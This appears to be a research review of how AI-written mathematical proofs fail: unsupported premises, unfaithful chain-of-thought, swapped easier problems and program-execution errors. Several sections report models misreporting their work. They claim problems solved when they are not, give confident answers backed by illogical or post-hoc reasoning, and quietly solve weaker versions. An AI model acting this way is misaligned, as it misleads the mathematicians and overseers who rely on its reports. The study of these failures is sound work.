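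OpenAI's *First Proof?* (2026), a collection of its models' attempts at all ten questions, contains a less clear-cut case. In the attempt at Question 1, the model reaches the right answer but describes its key estimate as "a convenient repackaging" of standard results scattered through the literature. It names the papers and sections and outlines how to combine them, so the estimate has sources and part of a proof. The estimate could still be wrong if the papers do not contain what the model needs. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) cautions that such attempts are hard to verify without expert review.

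The definition is hardest to apply when a model applies a real theorem to a problem that doesn't meet its conditions. The theorem has a source, but the claim that its conditions hold in the problem usually has none, and that claim is the unsupported premise. Some AI proofs for Question 7 relied on a rule about the Euler characteristic, a number that describes a shape. Under this rule, a shape that covers another twice has twice its Euler characteristic. The rule is true of shapes built from finitely many pieces, but the proofs used it for infinite ones. Shmuel Weinberger, who contributed the question, describes an infinite shape that covers another twice even though both have Euler characteristic 1.

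### Eight proofs, none of them correct

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee tested how common such premises are by running Gemini 2.5 Flash on Questions 1, 2 and 5 with First Proof's prompt. They chose these questions because the commentary had already described invented citations or unsupported premises in answers to them. They planned three runs per question, but one run hit a usage limit, which left eight proofs.

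None of Flash's answers was correct. It wrongly answered yes to Question 1 in all three runs. Question 2, from number theory, asks whether a single function W can make a certain integral finite and nonzero when it is paired with a suitable partner from each member of a large family. The correct answer is yes, but Flash said no both times. Question 5 asks for a definition and a theorem, and all three attempts had the right form but were wrong or incomplete.

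The proofs contained 22 citations. An automatic search matched 16 to papers and left six for a person to check. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not confirm that any citation was invented, but some may have been. The search accepts a reference if a single surname or half the words of the title match a result, and it matched one number theory citation to a paper on gravitational waves. One bibliography also listed lecture notes that Banerjee and Bhattacharjee could not find.

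One reader then went through the proofs by hand and found at least one unsupported premise in each:

| Proof | What Flash assumed | Phrase that introduced it | Did the automatic detector find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question 1, run 1 | μ is equivalent to the free field | "fundamental result" | Yes |
| Question 1, run 2 | The corrected cube of the field has well-defined averages | "standard result" | Yes |
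| Question 1, run 3 | Corrected powers of a shifted field expand as in ordinary algebra | None | No |
| Question 2, run 1 | A known formula still holds after the question's change to the integral | None | No |
| Question 2, run 2 | No choice of functions can remove the integral's infinite values | "fundamental result" | Yes |
| Question 5, runs 1 and 3 | Results for the classical setting hold in the more general one | None | No, in either run |
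| Question 5, run 2 | The main criterion follows from the definition or a standard argument | "follows directly", "standard argument" | Yes |

Hairer's solution to Question 1 supports the reader's judgment of the second run. He points out that in three dimensions the corrected cube does not define a random field, even in the sense of averages. In the second run on Question 2, Flash assumed the opposite of the claim it was supposed to prove.

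### Searching for "it is well known"

The detector in the table first uses a program to search the proof for phrases that often introduce an unproved claim, such as "fundamental result", "classical", "clearly" and "follows immediately". It then passes each sentence that contains one, with 300 characters of surrounding text, to a model judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The judge's instructions are to confirm a sentence only if it makes a nontrivial claim that the proof depends on, and the text shown to the judge contains neither a proof nor a citation.

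The search flagged six sentences. The judge confirmed five, and the reader agreed with all five, so the precision (the share of confirmed flags that were right) was 5/5. The sixth was the harmless remark about smooth functions and H¹. It was the only test of whether the judge would reject a trivial claim, but a formatting error crashed the judge before it reached a verdict. A judge that confirmed every sentence would have had the same precision on the other five. Five verdicts are also a very small sample. A judge that was right only 55 per cent of the time would get all five right in about one such sample in 20.

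Recall, the share of real cases that a detector finds, was 4/8. With only eight proofs, the true recall could be from about 16 to 84 per cent. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee combine recall and precision into a score of 0.667, but this score has no clear meaning because their recall counts proofs and their precision counts sentences. The 300-character window could also cause false alarms in longer proofs, because a claim proved two pages earlier would look unsupported.

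In all four misses, Flash used a premise without stating it, so the search had no phrase to match. In the third run on Question 1, it expanded the powers of u + ψ with the usual binomial formula, as in (u + ψ)² = u² + 2uψ + ψ², without claiming that this was allowed. But these powers are corrected by subtracting quantities that grow without limit, and in three dimensions the shift changes what has to be subtracted.

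Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest a second check that would compare the conditions of every named theorem with the problem. They expect it would have caught three of the four misses, but not the binomial formula, which has no theorem's name attached. They did not build this check, which would be much harder than a phrase search because it would require understanding the mathematics. They also suspect that implicit premises are more common in stronger models, which have learned more theorems that they can misapply. The errors in Question 7 fit this idea, but nobody counted them. Describing the effect on a human reader, Hairer told The Washington Post that it takes a lot of effort to convince oneself that an AI proof is right and that the technology "doesn't write in an honest way".

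### Would access to the literature help?

A common remedy for false claims is retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program fetches relevant documents and adds them to the model's prompt. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee argue that this leaves unsupported premises untouched. Their argument rests on three premises:

- Retrieval corrects a claim only if the model ties the claim to a source.
- A model that treats a claim as background knowledge does not tie it to a source.
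- Claims of this kind, and not invented citations, caused the failures in the eight proofs.

The audit supports the last of these for the proofs it covers, but it can't establish how common the problem is. The eight proofs came from three questions chosen for these faults, so they aren't a random sample. Even in random samples of eight, a model that relied on unsupported premises in only 69 per cent of its proofs would do so in all eight about one time in 20. Flash is also a mid-tier model. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee suggest that stronger models may cite a specific named result and invent one when none fits, while weaker models use phrases such as "fundamental result", but eight proofs are too few to tell. The eight proofs do show that a proof's decisive claim can be false even when every citation in it is real.

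The weak point is the premise about what retrieval can correct. That premise holds for citation checking, which examines only references already in the text. But retrieval adds text before the model writes, which can change the claims it makes. For Question 1, the right theorem was easy to find. The abstract of Barashkov and Gubinelli's paper states that μ is singular with respect to the free field, and the introduction by Hairer and colleagues gives the results for two and three dimensions in one sentence. A search for how the two measures relate could therefore have supplied the correct theorem and the condition on the dimension. Banerjee and Bhattacharjee acknowledge that they did not test retrieval directly.

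Models with access to the literature had mixed results. On Question 1, ChatGPT 5.2 Pro cited Hairer's own note, so it had a source for the correct result, but Scientific American reported that the models failed to fill in the gaps in the note's sketch of a proof. On Question 7, a false theorem about fixed points appeared in answers produced both with and without web search. Weinberger refutes the theorem with the example of sliding the whole number line to one side, which moves every point even though the theorem predicts a fixed point.

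*A First Proof Sprint* (Corneli, 2026) describes a worse outcome. Under human direction, Claude agents wrote proofs and Codex agents criticised them, with archives of online mathematics to draw on. Their solution to Question 1 presents the equivalence of μ and the free field as a "Key fact" and credits it to a 2020 paper by Barashkov and Gubinelli, who proved the opposite that year. The citation makes the claim an appeal to recalled authority rather than an unsupported premise, but the claim is just as false. After review, the team listed the problem as closed, with the wrong answer.

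Retrieval can also create new errors of this kind. Sun warns that an agent may fetch a valid theorem, overlook one of its conditions and use it to justify a flawed step.

Retrieval may therefore help stop models from relying on unsupported premises, but it probably won't be enough on its own. The model also needs a reason to look up claims that it treats as known, such as a rule that every claim the argument depends on must have a proof or an exact source. An and colleagues built part of such a rule into QED, their system for writing and checking proofs. The writing agent must mark every difficult original step and prove it in full detail, without words such as "clearly" or "obviously". When An and colleagues removed the marking rule on two probability problems, the agent worked out the easier half of the result and only sketched the harder half.

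Sun's results suggest that the benefit of strict rules may be modest. The strict checker rejected all 10 flawed proofs and approved eight of the 11 valid ones. The same model, reading sentence by sentence without the rules on sources and conditions, rejected nine flawed proofs and approved nine valid ones. Both were right on 18 of the 21 proofs, but the strict checker's result is better for someone who wants to avoid false theorems. The comparison is uncertain because Gemini 3.1 Pro judged all 21 correctly when Sun just asked it to find flaws. Sun suspects that the model had learned from online discussions of the problems.

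### When the claims are sound but the solution is not

Banerjee and Bhattacharjee's taxonomy has four categories: inventing citations, using unsupported premises, solving an easier problem without saying so, and failing to show that separately correct steps fit together.

Question 3, by Lauren Williams, shows how a model can solve the wrong problem. A Markov chain moves at random among a set of states, and its stationary distribution is the long-run share of time it spends in each. The task is to find a chain whose stationary distribution is given by certain polynomials, without using those polynomials in the chain's rules. The best answers in First Proof's own tests used the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, which proposes a move and then accepts or rejects it based on the target distribution's probabilities. This method works for any distribution, but here it puts the forbidden polynomials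 into the rules. In other runs the model replaced the polynomials with a related family for which Williams and two colleagues had already published a solution. Corneli's team gave that published chain as its answer and listed this problem as closed too.

Changing the order of a few words can have the same effect. Question 2 asks for one function W that works for every member of the family. In some attempts, the model chose a different W for each member. Paul Nelson, who contributed the question, notes that this version is much easier and has a well-known solution. Some of these attempts included a statement that the problem they solved was weaker, and others did not.

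Unlike a solution with an unsupported premise, such a solution can consist entirely of true, fully proved claims. Its fault is that the theorem does not answer the question. Checking each claim would not reveal this, so QED compares the original problem word by word with the statement that the proof establishes. The two failures overlap if the model asserts, without proof, that solving the easier problem also solves the original one.

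Question 8, by Mohammed Abouzaid, shows how correct steps can fail to fit together. It concerns surfaces made of flat pieces in four-dimensional space, with exactly four pieces meeting at each corner. The task is to decide whether one can always smooth the corners and edges while preserving a geometric condition called Lagrangian. The best AI solutions correctly showed how to smooth the surface near any one corner. To do this, they changed the coordinates around each corner and edge to a standard form, but did not show that these changes agree where the regions meet. In one solution, smoothing the corners altered the surface near the edges, so the method for the edges no longer applied.

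An unsupported premise is a claim that the model relies on without giving a reason, whereas here the argument that would connect the local results is missing. The two failures can overlap, because a model can cover such a gap with a false claim. The other solution to Question 8 claimed that one can choose non-overlapping regions around the corners and edges, although every edge ends at a corner. Abouzaid's commentary says he knew in advance that there had to be a gap, because the solutions never discussed whether the coordinate changes were compatible, and that finding the exact step that failed then took a careful reading. This is nearly the reverse of the remark Banerjee and Bhattacharjee credit to him, that this kind of gap is especially insidious because the proof looks complete.

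## Confident answers that the written reasoning does not support

The 2024 Putnam, an American mathematics competition for undergraduates, included the problem of finding every positive integer n for which there are positive integers a, b and c with

2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a solution by Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, running without its long-reasoning mode, to a problem that asks for which positive integers n the equation 2aⁿ + 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ has a solution in positive integers a, b and c. The correct answer is n = 1 alone. For n = 1 the model gave an example with b = 3 and c = 2, but swapped the two values when it calculated. For n = 2 it tried a = 1, b = 2 and c = 2, which fails because the left side is 14 and the right side is 16. It then wrote that it had carefully examined the constraints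 and found no solutions for any n from 2 upwards, and it gave the correct answer.

One failed attempt at n = 2 proves almost nothing, but the missing argument is short. If a solution existed for some n ≥ 2, dividing out common factors would give one in which a, b and c have no common factor above 1.

- For n ≥ 3, 3bⁿ = 4cⁿ − 2aⁿ is even, so b is even and 8 divides bⁿ. Then 2aⁿ = 4cⁿ − 3bⁿ is a multiple of 4, so a is even too. Now 8 divides the whole left side of the equation, so c is also even, which is a contradiction.
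- For n = 2, 2a² and 4c² must leave the same remainder when divided by 3. The possible remainders are 0 and 2 for 2a², and 0 and 1 for 4c², so 3 divides both a and c. Then 9 divides 3b², so 3 divides b as well, which is again a contradiction.

Claude's answer is ungrounded because it does not follow from the steps shown. Whether the reasoning is also unfaithful depends on what led Claude to the answer. The table lists four ways a model could arrive at n = 1. The first three are invented examples, and the last is one interpretation of what Claude did.

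| What the model writes | What led to the answer | Do the steps support the answer? | Did the steps produce it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full proof | Working through the proof | Yes | Yes |
| The full proof | Remembering the answer | Yes | No |
| "I tried one case and am guessing that the rest fail too" | That guess | No | Yes |
| One failed case and a claim of careful examination | A guess or a memory | No | No |

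Both mixed rows have real examples. In three of the FrontierMath runs that Naskręcki described, the model interpolated from small cases to a large integer. Its steps did not support the answer, but as far as anyone can tell, they produced it.

Arcuschin and colleagues found the reverse in Gemini 2.5 Flash. When asked whether the Ajay River in India is south of the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, the model wrote that India is in the Northern Hemisphere and Argentina in the Southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it wrote that "south of" has little meaning for places on different continents, and again answered no. In 200 responses to each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times to the second. The hemisphere argument supports the first answer, but a model that relied on it would have answered yes to the second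 question. The test shows a mismatch between two sets of responses, so it cannot prove that any one response is unfaithful.

A mathematician who wants to use a theorem needs a grounded proof, however the model found it, but someone who reads a trace to predict how the model will behave on the next problem needs the reasoning to be faithful. Readers of published AI mathematics can usually check only whether the proof is grounded. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that when OpenAI released its mathematics papers in October 2026, it included summaries of the model's attempts at only ten problems.

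### Illogical shortcuts to right answers

To find more solutions like Claude's, Arcuschin and colleagues used PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam problems. They kept 215 of its 326 problems, leaving out those whose answers are easy to guess, such as yes or no. They discarded every response with a wrong final answer, because a bad step in such a response is more likely to be an ordinary mistake.

A model judge first picked out the critical steps in each remaining response, meaning those the answer depends on if the written argument is taken at face value. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, this time with long reasoning, then answered eight yes-or-no questions about each step, including whether the step made an obviously invalid deduction. If all eight answers matched the pattern for an unacknowledged illogical step, the researchers read the response themselves.

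They compared three pairs of models, each with one reasoning model and one ordinary model from the same developer. The number of right answers determines how many responses the search could cover:

| Developer | Ordinary model | Right answers | Reasoning model | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69 of 215 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet with thinking | 114 of 215 |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V3 | 81 of 215 | DeepSeek R1 | 172 of 215 |
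| Alibaba | Qwen 72B | 41 of 215 | QwQ 32B Preview | 115 of 215 |

In all three pairs, a smaller share of the reasoning model's correct answers contained a shortcut. Arcuschin and colleagues put the gap at 17.1 percentage points and treat their rates as lower bounds. The samples are small enough that a single shortcut changes Qwen 72B's rate by 2.4 points. Still, the gap appears in models from three developers, so it is unlikely to come from one company's training methods.

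The 2026 version of the paper repeats the analysis with a newer judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The two judges agreed on 98.3 per cent of steps, and the gap widened slightly to 18.7 points. The stable gap is more useful than the agreement rate, because judges can easily agree when most steps are unremarkable. The responses and the method stayed the same, so the update only tests whether the finding depends on the choice of judge.

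The shortcuts do not seem to depend on the models having seen the problems before. On the 2024 exam, held after the models' training data ended, the judge flagged 17 responses and the researchers confirmed 14. The shortcuts are also not random, since when the models retried the problems with confirmed shortcuts, 65 per cent of the new responses contained one, compared with a baseline of 18.8 per cent.

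The experiment shows clearly that the answers were ungrounded, but it gives weaker evidence that the shortcuts were unfaithful, meaning that something other than the written steps produced the answers. Arcuschin and colleagues argue for unfaithfulness by contradiction. If the written steps had produced the answer, the model would have reached it through a plainly invalid deduction. Yet DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet recognised the same steps as illogical when they judged their own responses in a fresh conversation, so the paper concludes that something else more plausibly led to the answer. However, the models may have made a real mistake and recognised it later, just as a person can make a bad deduction under pressure and spot it at once the next day.

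Arcuschin and colleagues expect such shortcuts to persist under current training. Reinforcement learning usually rewards a correct final answer, and Claude's solution to the Putnam problem would earn the same reward as the proof by divisibility.

### Answers that do not depend on the steps

*Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (Yee et al., 2024) tests how much a model's answer depends on its written reasoning by planting errors in chains of thought and letting the model continue. Models often reached the right answer anyway. The recovery is faithful if the model corrects the error in the text, and unfaithful if it continues from the error without correcting it. The domino trace that incorrectly gives f(8) as 143 and then correctly gives f(10) as 571 looks like an unfaithful recovery. Models recovered more often when the error was obvious or the context contained more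 evidence for the right answer, but these conditions affected faithful and unfaithful recoveries differently, so Yee and colleagues conclude that the two have different causes.

When the written steps don't support a right answer, the model may already have had the answer and held on to it. Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Answer-Centric or Reasoning-Driven?*, varied how clearly the prompt revealed the final answer. Performance fell by about 27 per cent when they hid the answer, even though the complete reasoning was still in the prompt. They interpret this as a sign that models anchor on answers and fit the reasoning to them afterwards. Because the answers were visible in the prompt, the experiment is only indirect evidence about answers remembered from training. Arcuschin and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Cox (2025), who predicted models' answers from their internal activity before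 the models had written any explanation. When Cox induced the models to change their answers, the models could invent facts to justify the new ones.

The questions about the river and the salt flat belong to a larger test of this kind. Arcuschin and colleagues wrote 4,834 pairs of questions that compare two things in opposite orders, for example which of two films came out later. Each model answered every question ten times. They counted a pair as unfaithful if it met three conditions:

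- The model's accuracy on the two questions differed by at least 50 percentage points.
- On questions of the same type, its answers leaned towards yes or no by at least 5 per cent.
- The right answer to the question it did worse on went against that leaning.

The rate was 13.49 per cent for GPT-4o-mini, 7.42 per cent for Claude Haiku 3.5, 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek R1 and 0.04 per cent, or two pairs, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a small reasoning budget. The reasoning models did better here too, but all these models date from the first half of 2025 or earlier.

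Poor recall could explain some of the cases. Calderon and colleagues found that models recall a fact more easily when the question follows the order of the original text, so swapping two films might change which release dates a model recalls. Among models with at least 30 unfaithful pairs, the model changed only the facts in a median of 52 per cent of the pairs, and many of these may be recall errors. Recall cannot explain the median of 18 per cent in which the model kept the facts the same and changed only the argument, as Gemini did with the salt flat.

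### Olympiad proofs and the claim to have finished

In March 2025 Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues published *Proof or Bluff?*, a test of whether models could write complete proofs. Expert graders marked the models' answers to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad. Every model in the first release averaged less than 5 per cent of the 42 available points. Gemini 2.5 Pro, added soon afterwards, scored about 25 per cent. These models had done well in competitions that require only a final number, so the low scores showed that success in those competitions is weak evidence that a model can write proofs.

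The models also consistently presented the problems as solved. A human contestant who is stuck usually knows it, and may hand in a partial argument or a blank page. In many of the failed proofs, the model produced a final answer before completing the reasoning.

Scores rose quickly after that. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 had earned 28 of 42 points at the International Mathematical Olympiad, but only after experts translated the problems into formal languages (Jiang, Liang and colleagues, *From Solvers to Research*, 2026). In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each earned 35 points with proofs in ordinary language. By August 2026, the best models were working on research problems. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026) presents ten results that each solve a long-standing open problem or make substantial progress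 on one.

Results that a company chooses to publish cannot show how its model behaves when it fails. Leech and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's mass release in October covered 372 of the 4,000 or so problems it had given its model, or roughly 9 per cent. OpenAI described 63 per cent of the 372 as fully solved and another 27 per cent as solved in special cases. Within four days, 14 of the proofs had needed repairs, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Nobody outside the company knows how often the model wrongly claimed success on the other 3,600 or so problems.

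False claims of success had not disappeared. *Viva La Vida* (2026) documents a run in which Gemini 3.1 Pro claimed to have resolved a problem, with 3/5 as the value of an unknown constant, and also claimed that the known bound of 2/3 could be improved. Both claims were false. The system passed the attempt to three checking models. Two rejected it, and the third failed to respond because of a technical error. The software stored all three results as rejections, so the record showed a unanimous verdict. A system needs to record missing answers separately so that they are not mistaken for confident ones.

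### When guessing pays

A common explanation for why models rarely admit a gap is that most tests give them no reason to. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, a blank earns 0 and a wrong answer costs k points. If the chance of being right is p, the expected score from answering is

p − k(1 − p).

This is above zero when p > k/(1 + k). On most benchmarks a wrong answer scores no lower than a blank, so k is 0 and answering raises the expected score whenever there is any chance of being right. A model that guesses on every question will outscore an otherwise identical model that leaves some blank.

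To make answering worthwhile only when the chance exceeds some threshold t, the tester can set k = t/(1 − t), because k/(1 + k) is then exactly t. For t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25 = 3 points:

| Chance of being right | Expected score, no penalty | Expected score, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.10 | −2.60 |
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 |

Some multiple-choice tests already use a milder penalty. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026), a study of scoring rules, includes a prompt under which a wrong answer loses 1/(N − 1) points on a question with N choices. This corresponds to t = 1/N, the chance of guessing right at random. With four choices the penalty is a third of a point, so a blind guess scores zero on average. A model that can rule out one choice has a one-in-three chance of being right and gains a ninth of a point on average by guessing. The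 rule therefore still encourages guesses that are far from certain.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) attributes false statements to both training and scoring. It argues that a model trained to imitate text will produce some false statements even if all its training text is true, because producing only valid statements is at least as hard as telling valid statements from invalid ones. Models are especially likely to make errors about facts that appear only once in the training data, such as an obscure person's birthday, because they have no pattern to infer them from. Later training could teach the model to say that it does not know, but developers want high scores on the main benchmarks, which reward guessing. Kalai and colleagues propose adding penalties for wrong answers to existing benchmarks and stating the threshold t in the instructions.

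The arithmetic is correct, but there are several reasons to doubt that scoring explains most of the problem or that changing the scoring would solve it.

A penalty for wrong answers helps only if the model can estimate its own chance of being right. With a penalty of 3 points, a model that thinks it has a 90 per cent chance expects to gain 0.6 points by answering. If its real chance is 50 per cent, it loses 1 point on average. Models can find some of their own errors. In *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested a version of their proof-writing system, Ansatz, that reviewed its own claims before storing them. A fresh verifier later checked 206 of the 828 stored claims and rejected 20. This 10 per cent is only a rough estimate of the error rate, because the sample was not random and the verifier was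 also a model. Still, a proof that builds on many such claims could easily contain a false one.

Penalties for wrong answers also don't discourage bad reasoning that reaches a right answer. All the Putnam shortcuts led to correct answers, so a grader who looks only at the last line would give Claude's solution full marks under any value of t. Discouraging such shortcuts requires grading the steps.

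Arcuschin and colleagues' data also suggest that the tendency to answer is not just a response to the scoring rule. When they explicitly allowed the answer "N/A" in the paired questions, most models became slightly more faithful, but the problem remained. This result does not refute Kalai and colleagues, because permission to abstain is a weaker incentive than a penalty for wrong answers. The base model Llama 3.1 70B, which had not been trained to act as an assistant, had an unfaithful rate of 3.25 per cent, compared with 2.09 per cent for Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. Assistant training therefore cannot be the only cause of unsupported answers, which fits Kalai and colleagues' account of imitation better than their account of benchmarks.

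Longer reasoning can make a model less likely to abstain. With a budget of 1,024 tokens, Claude 3.7 Sonnet gave no clear yes or no in at least one of its ten responses to 27.1 per cent of the questions, but with 64,000 tokens this fell to 6.5 per cent. The extra reasoning presumably helped the model find some of the answers. But the researchers also found questions that the model declined to answer for lack of information with the small budget and answered with invented reasons with the large one. The rate of unfaithful pairs rose slightly with the larger budget.

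### First Proof's third batch

In October 2026 First Proof tried penalizing wrong answers in research mathematics. Its third test gave five systems ten new problems whose human proofs ran to at most 12 pages, with the same time limit and blind grading as the second batch. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) lists separate grades for correctness, exposition and attribution. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues report that correctness scores ranged from −1 to 1, with zero for a blank, and that a score of at least 0.5 counted as correct. First Proof (2026) explains that the negative scores were meant to make giving no answer better than giving a wrong one.

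Only Siege, a set of proof-writing instructions from Anthropic that ran on Claude Opus 5.5, made use of this, declining five of the ten problems. The other four systems submitted something for every problem. The two columns on the right of the table show illustrative totals, with 1 point for each correct proof and a deduction of 1 or 3 points for every other submission. They are not First Proof's own totals, since referees could also give scores in between.

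| System | Correct | Not correct | Declined | Total, penalty of 1 | Total, penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | 9 | 1 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 7 | 3 | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| MerLean | 4 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −14 |
| Siege | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | −3 |
| Humanize | 0 | 10 | 0 | −10 | −30 |

MerLean solved one more problem than Siege, but Siege scores higher if the penalty for a wrong proof is more than a quarter of a point. With a penalty of 1, which corresponds to t = 0.5, submitting five proofs raised Siege's score because three were correct. With a penalty of 3, it should have held back more of them.

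Answering every problem may have been reasonable for the strongest systems. GPT-6 Astra was right 70 per cent of the time, well above the 50 per cent needed to break even with a penalty of 1. Abstaining would have helped it only if it could tell which three proofs were wrong. Humanize, which ran on the open-weight model Kimi K3, would have done better to submit nothing, because all ten of its submissions contained major errors.

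A system that declines a problem also gives up the chance of a correct proof. Each of the ten problems was solved by at least one system, including the five that Siege declined. It is unclear whether Siege could have solved any of those five, because it ran without web search, which GPT-6 Astra, ProofCouncil and MerLean all had, and its underlying model was different. Running Siege again, told to submit its best attempt at every problem, would show how many correct proofs it lost by declining and how many wrong ones it avoided.

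Proofs had also improved since the second batch in June. OpenAI's model, running on its own, went from five correct solutions to seven, and the cost of its run fell from $117 to $36. ProofCouncil produced nine correct solutions for $1,888. MerLean also used GPT-6 Astra but solved three fewer problems than Astra did alone, so a harness does not always help.

Citations and exposition improved less than correctness. The referees judged the citations adequate in only four of GPT-6 Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. About a third of ProofCouncil's solutions received a negative average score for exposition, although nine of the ten were correct. An expert may therefore have to work hard to find the support for an answer, even when the solution contains it.

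## When the model writes and runs a program

Suppose Olivia has 23 dollars and buys five bagels at 3 dollars each. To find what she has left, a model can write a short program that multiplies 5 by 3 and subtracts the result from 23, instead of doing the arithmetic in prose. An interpreter runs the program and returns 8, and the model reports that Olivia has 8 dollars left. Interpreters almost never make arithmetic mistakes, so the remaining errors mostly come from how the model translates the question into code or interprets the output.

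The model sometimes has to interpret the program's output before it can answer. *Program of Thoughts Prompting* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which the program calculates that two trains meet 2.05 hours after 11 a.m. The question asks for a time of day, so the model has to convert 0.05 hours into three minutes and answer 1:03 p.m. If it reads 2.05 hours as two hours and five minutes, its answer is wrong even though the program was right.

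The bagel problem comes from *PAL* (Gao, Madaan and colleagues, 2022), which introduced program-aided language models in the same month. OpenAI's model Codex solved 72 per cent of GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, by writing programs. Google's larger PaLM solved 56.9 per cent in prose, but Codex itself solved 65.6 per cent in prose, which is the fairer comparison. The advantage of programs grew when Gao and colleagues replaced one number in each problem with a random number of up to seven digits. Codex then solved 61.2 per cent with programs and 23.1 per cent in prose. In 16 of the 25 cases they examined, the prose reasoning was nearly the same for the small and the large numbers, so the failure was in the arithmetic rather than the method.

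Chen and colleagues found that having the model write and run a program raised scores by an average of about 12 points over chain of thought on eight sets of mathematical and financial questions. Both methods required only a prompt with a few examples. Hu and colleagues describe how developers later trained models to use tools, at first on recorded examples and, since 2024, increasingly by reinforcement learning.

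### Writing code without running it

Code might help simply because it forces a model to state each step precisely. *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?* (Tong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) tested this with six models, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o-mini, on 40 kinds of task such as sorting, long arithmetic and graph problems.

| How the model worked | Correct answers |
|---|---|
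| It reasoned in prose | 17.21% |
| It wrote a program and worked out the output in text | 17.37% |
| It wrote the same program and Python ran it | 48.84% |

Writing the program made almost no difference until Python ran it. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had similarly found that Codex solved only 23.2 per cent of GSM8K problems when it had to work out its program's result itself. An exact solver had also helped with the swapping puzzles that Guo and colleagues used.

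In 33.08 per cent of Tong and colleagues' cases, the model incorrectly simulated a program that gave the right answer when Python ran it. That is about two-thirds of the 48.84 per cent of cases in which the program was correct. In only 1.61 per cent of cases, the program failed but the model got the right answer in text, so relying on the interpreter loses very few right answers. However, about half of the programs did not produce the right answer when Python ran them.

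### How models go wrong when they simulate a program

In *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces*, Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues (2025) examined the mistakes in such simulations. They gave DeepSeek-R1, o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 427 Python programs with 12 inputs each, and asked them to work out the results in text. For each program, five inputs were ordinary, five were extreme, such as very long lists, and two were invalid, which the model only had to recognise. Accuracy ranged from 85 to 98 per cent, depending on the model and the kind of input. This was higher than in Tong and colleagues' test, probably because the models were stronger and the programs were short, averaging 8 to 12 lines.

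The researchers read the failed traces and sorted them into nine categories. The table shows their combined counts for the four models on valid inputs.

| Category | Example | Failed traces |
|---|---|---|
| Computation | Gives 2 + 3 + 1 + 4/2 as 9 instead of 8 | 670 |
| Indexing | Takes the wrong part of a list | 127 |
| Misreported output | Works out "aaayyyaba" but reports "aaayyyaab" | 116 |
| Skipped statements | Leaves out updates inside a loop | 113 |
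| Missing verification | Treats 2639 as prime, although it is 7 × 13 × 29 | 99 |
| Misread input | Gets the length of the input wrong | 97 |
| Control flow | Treats a false condition as true | 89 |
| Misjudged built-in function | Gives a wrong result for a standard hash function | 55 |
| Hallucination | Makes up large numbers instead of computing them | 34 |

Almost half of the failures were computation errors, which a tool should be able to prevent. To test this, the researchers sampled 439 of these errors. For each one, they wrote a correct Python expression for the failed calculation, ran it, and gave the model the result and the correct part of its trace. This removed 258 of the errors, or 59 per cent. In some of the remaining 181 cases, the model did not use the correct value in its reasoning. In others, it made a new mistake or had also misunderstood a loop or a condition.

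The 59 per cent is hard to interpret because the researchers found each error by hand, and a model working alone would not have had that help. They also did not report how many errors would have disappeared if the models had tried again. Running the whole program would have removed every error, since the right answer was defined as the program's output, but a tool that supplies a single value still leaves the model to do the rest in prose.

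### Which errors produce a warning

When a model does run its program, some errors stop the program and others leave no sign.

| Error | What the user sees | Is there a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| The program crashes | An error message | Yes |
| The program solves a different problem | A normal result | No |
| The model misreads or ignores a correct output | An answer that conflicts with the output | Only if someone compares them |
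| The model invents the output of a program that never ran | What looks like a normal result | Only in the record of tool calls |
| The model presents a finite check as a general proof | A correct output and a broader claim | Only if someone compares them |

A crash is the easiest error to repair because the model can read the error message. *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026) tested agents that write programs to compute figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistics office. In one setup, 20 of 90 runs needed a repair. All 20 programs ran after the repair, but only 14 gave exactly the right result. The other six now failed without an error message. Across four setups, between 20.7 and 64.8 per cent of the programs that ran gave a wrong result. In the worst setup, most errors came from selecting the wrong part of the data.

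Wrong translations also caused most of the failures that Chen and colleagues studied. They examined 198 answers marked wrong on questions about financial tables and text. In 47 per cent the program used a wrong value, in 33 per cent it used a wrong calculation, and in 15 per cent it did both. The other 5 per cent were actually correct. An interpreter can't detect that a program uses last year's revenue instead of this year's. *Formalize, Don't Optimize* (2026) describes the same weakness in programs that call exact solvers. The solvers were reliable, so essentially every wrong solution came from the way the model had encoded the problem.

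An empty result can be just as misleading. *Solutions to Five Challenge Problems in Enumerative and Algorithmic Combinatorics* (2026) warns that when a solver finds nothing because of a rounding defect, the result looks exactly as it would if no solution existed.

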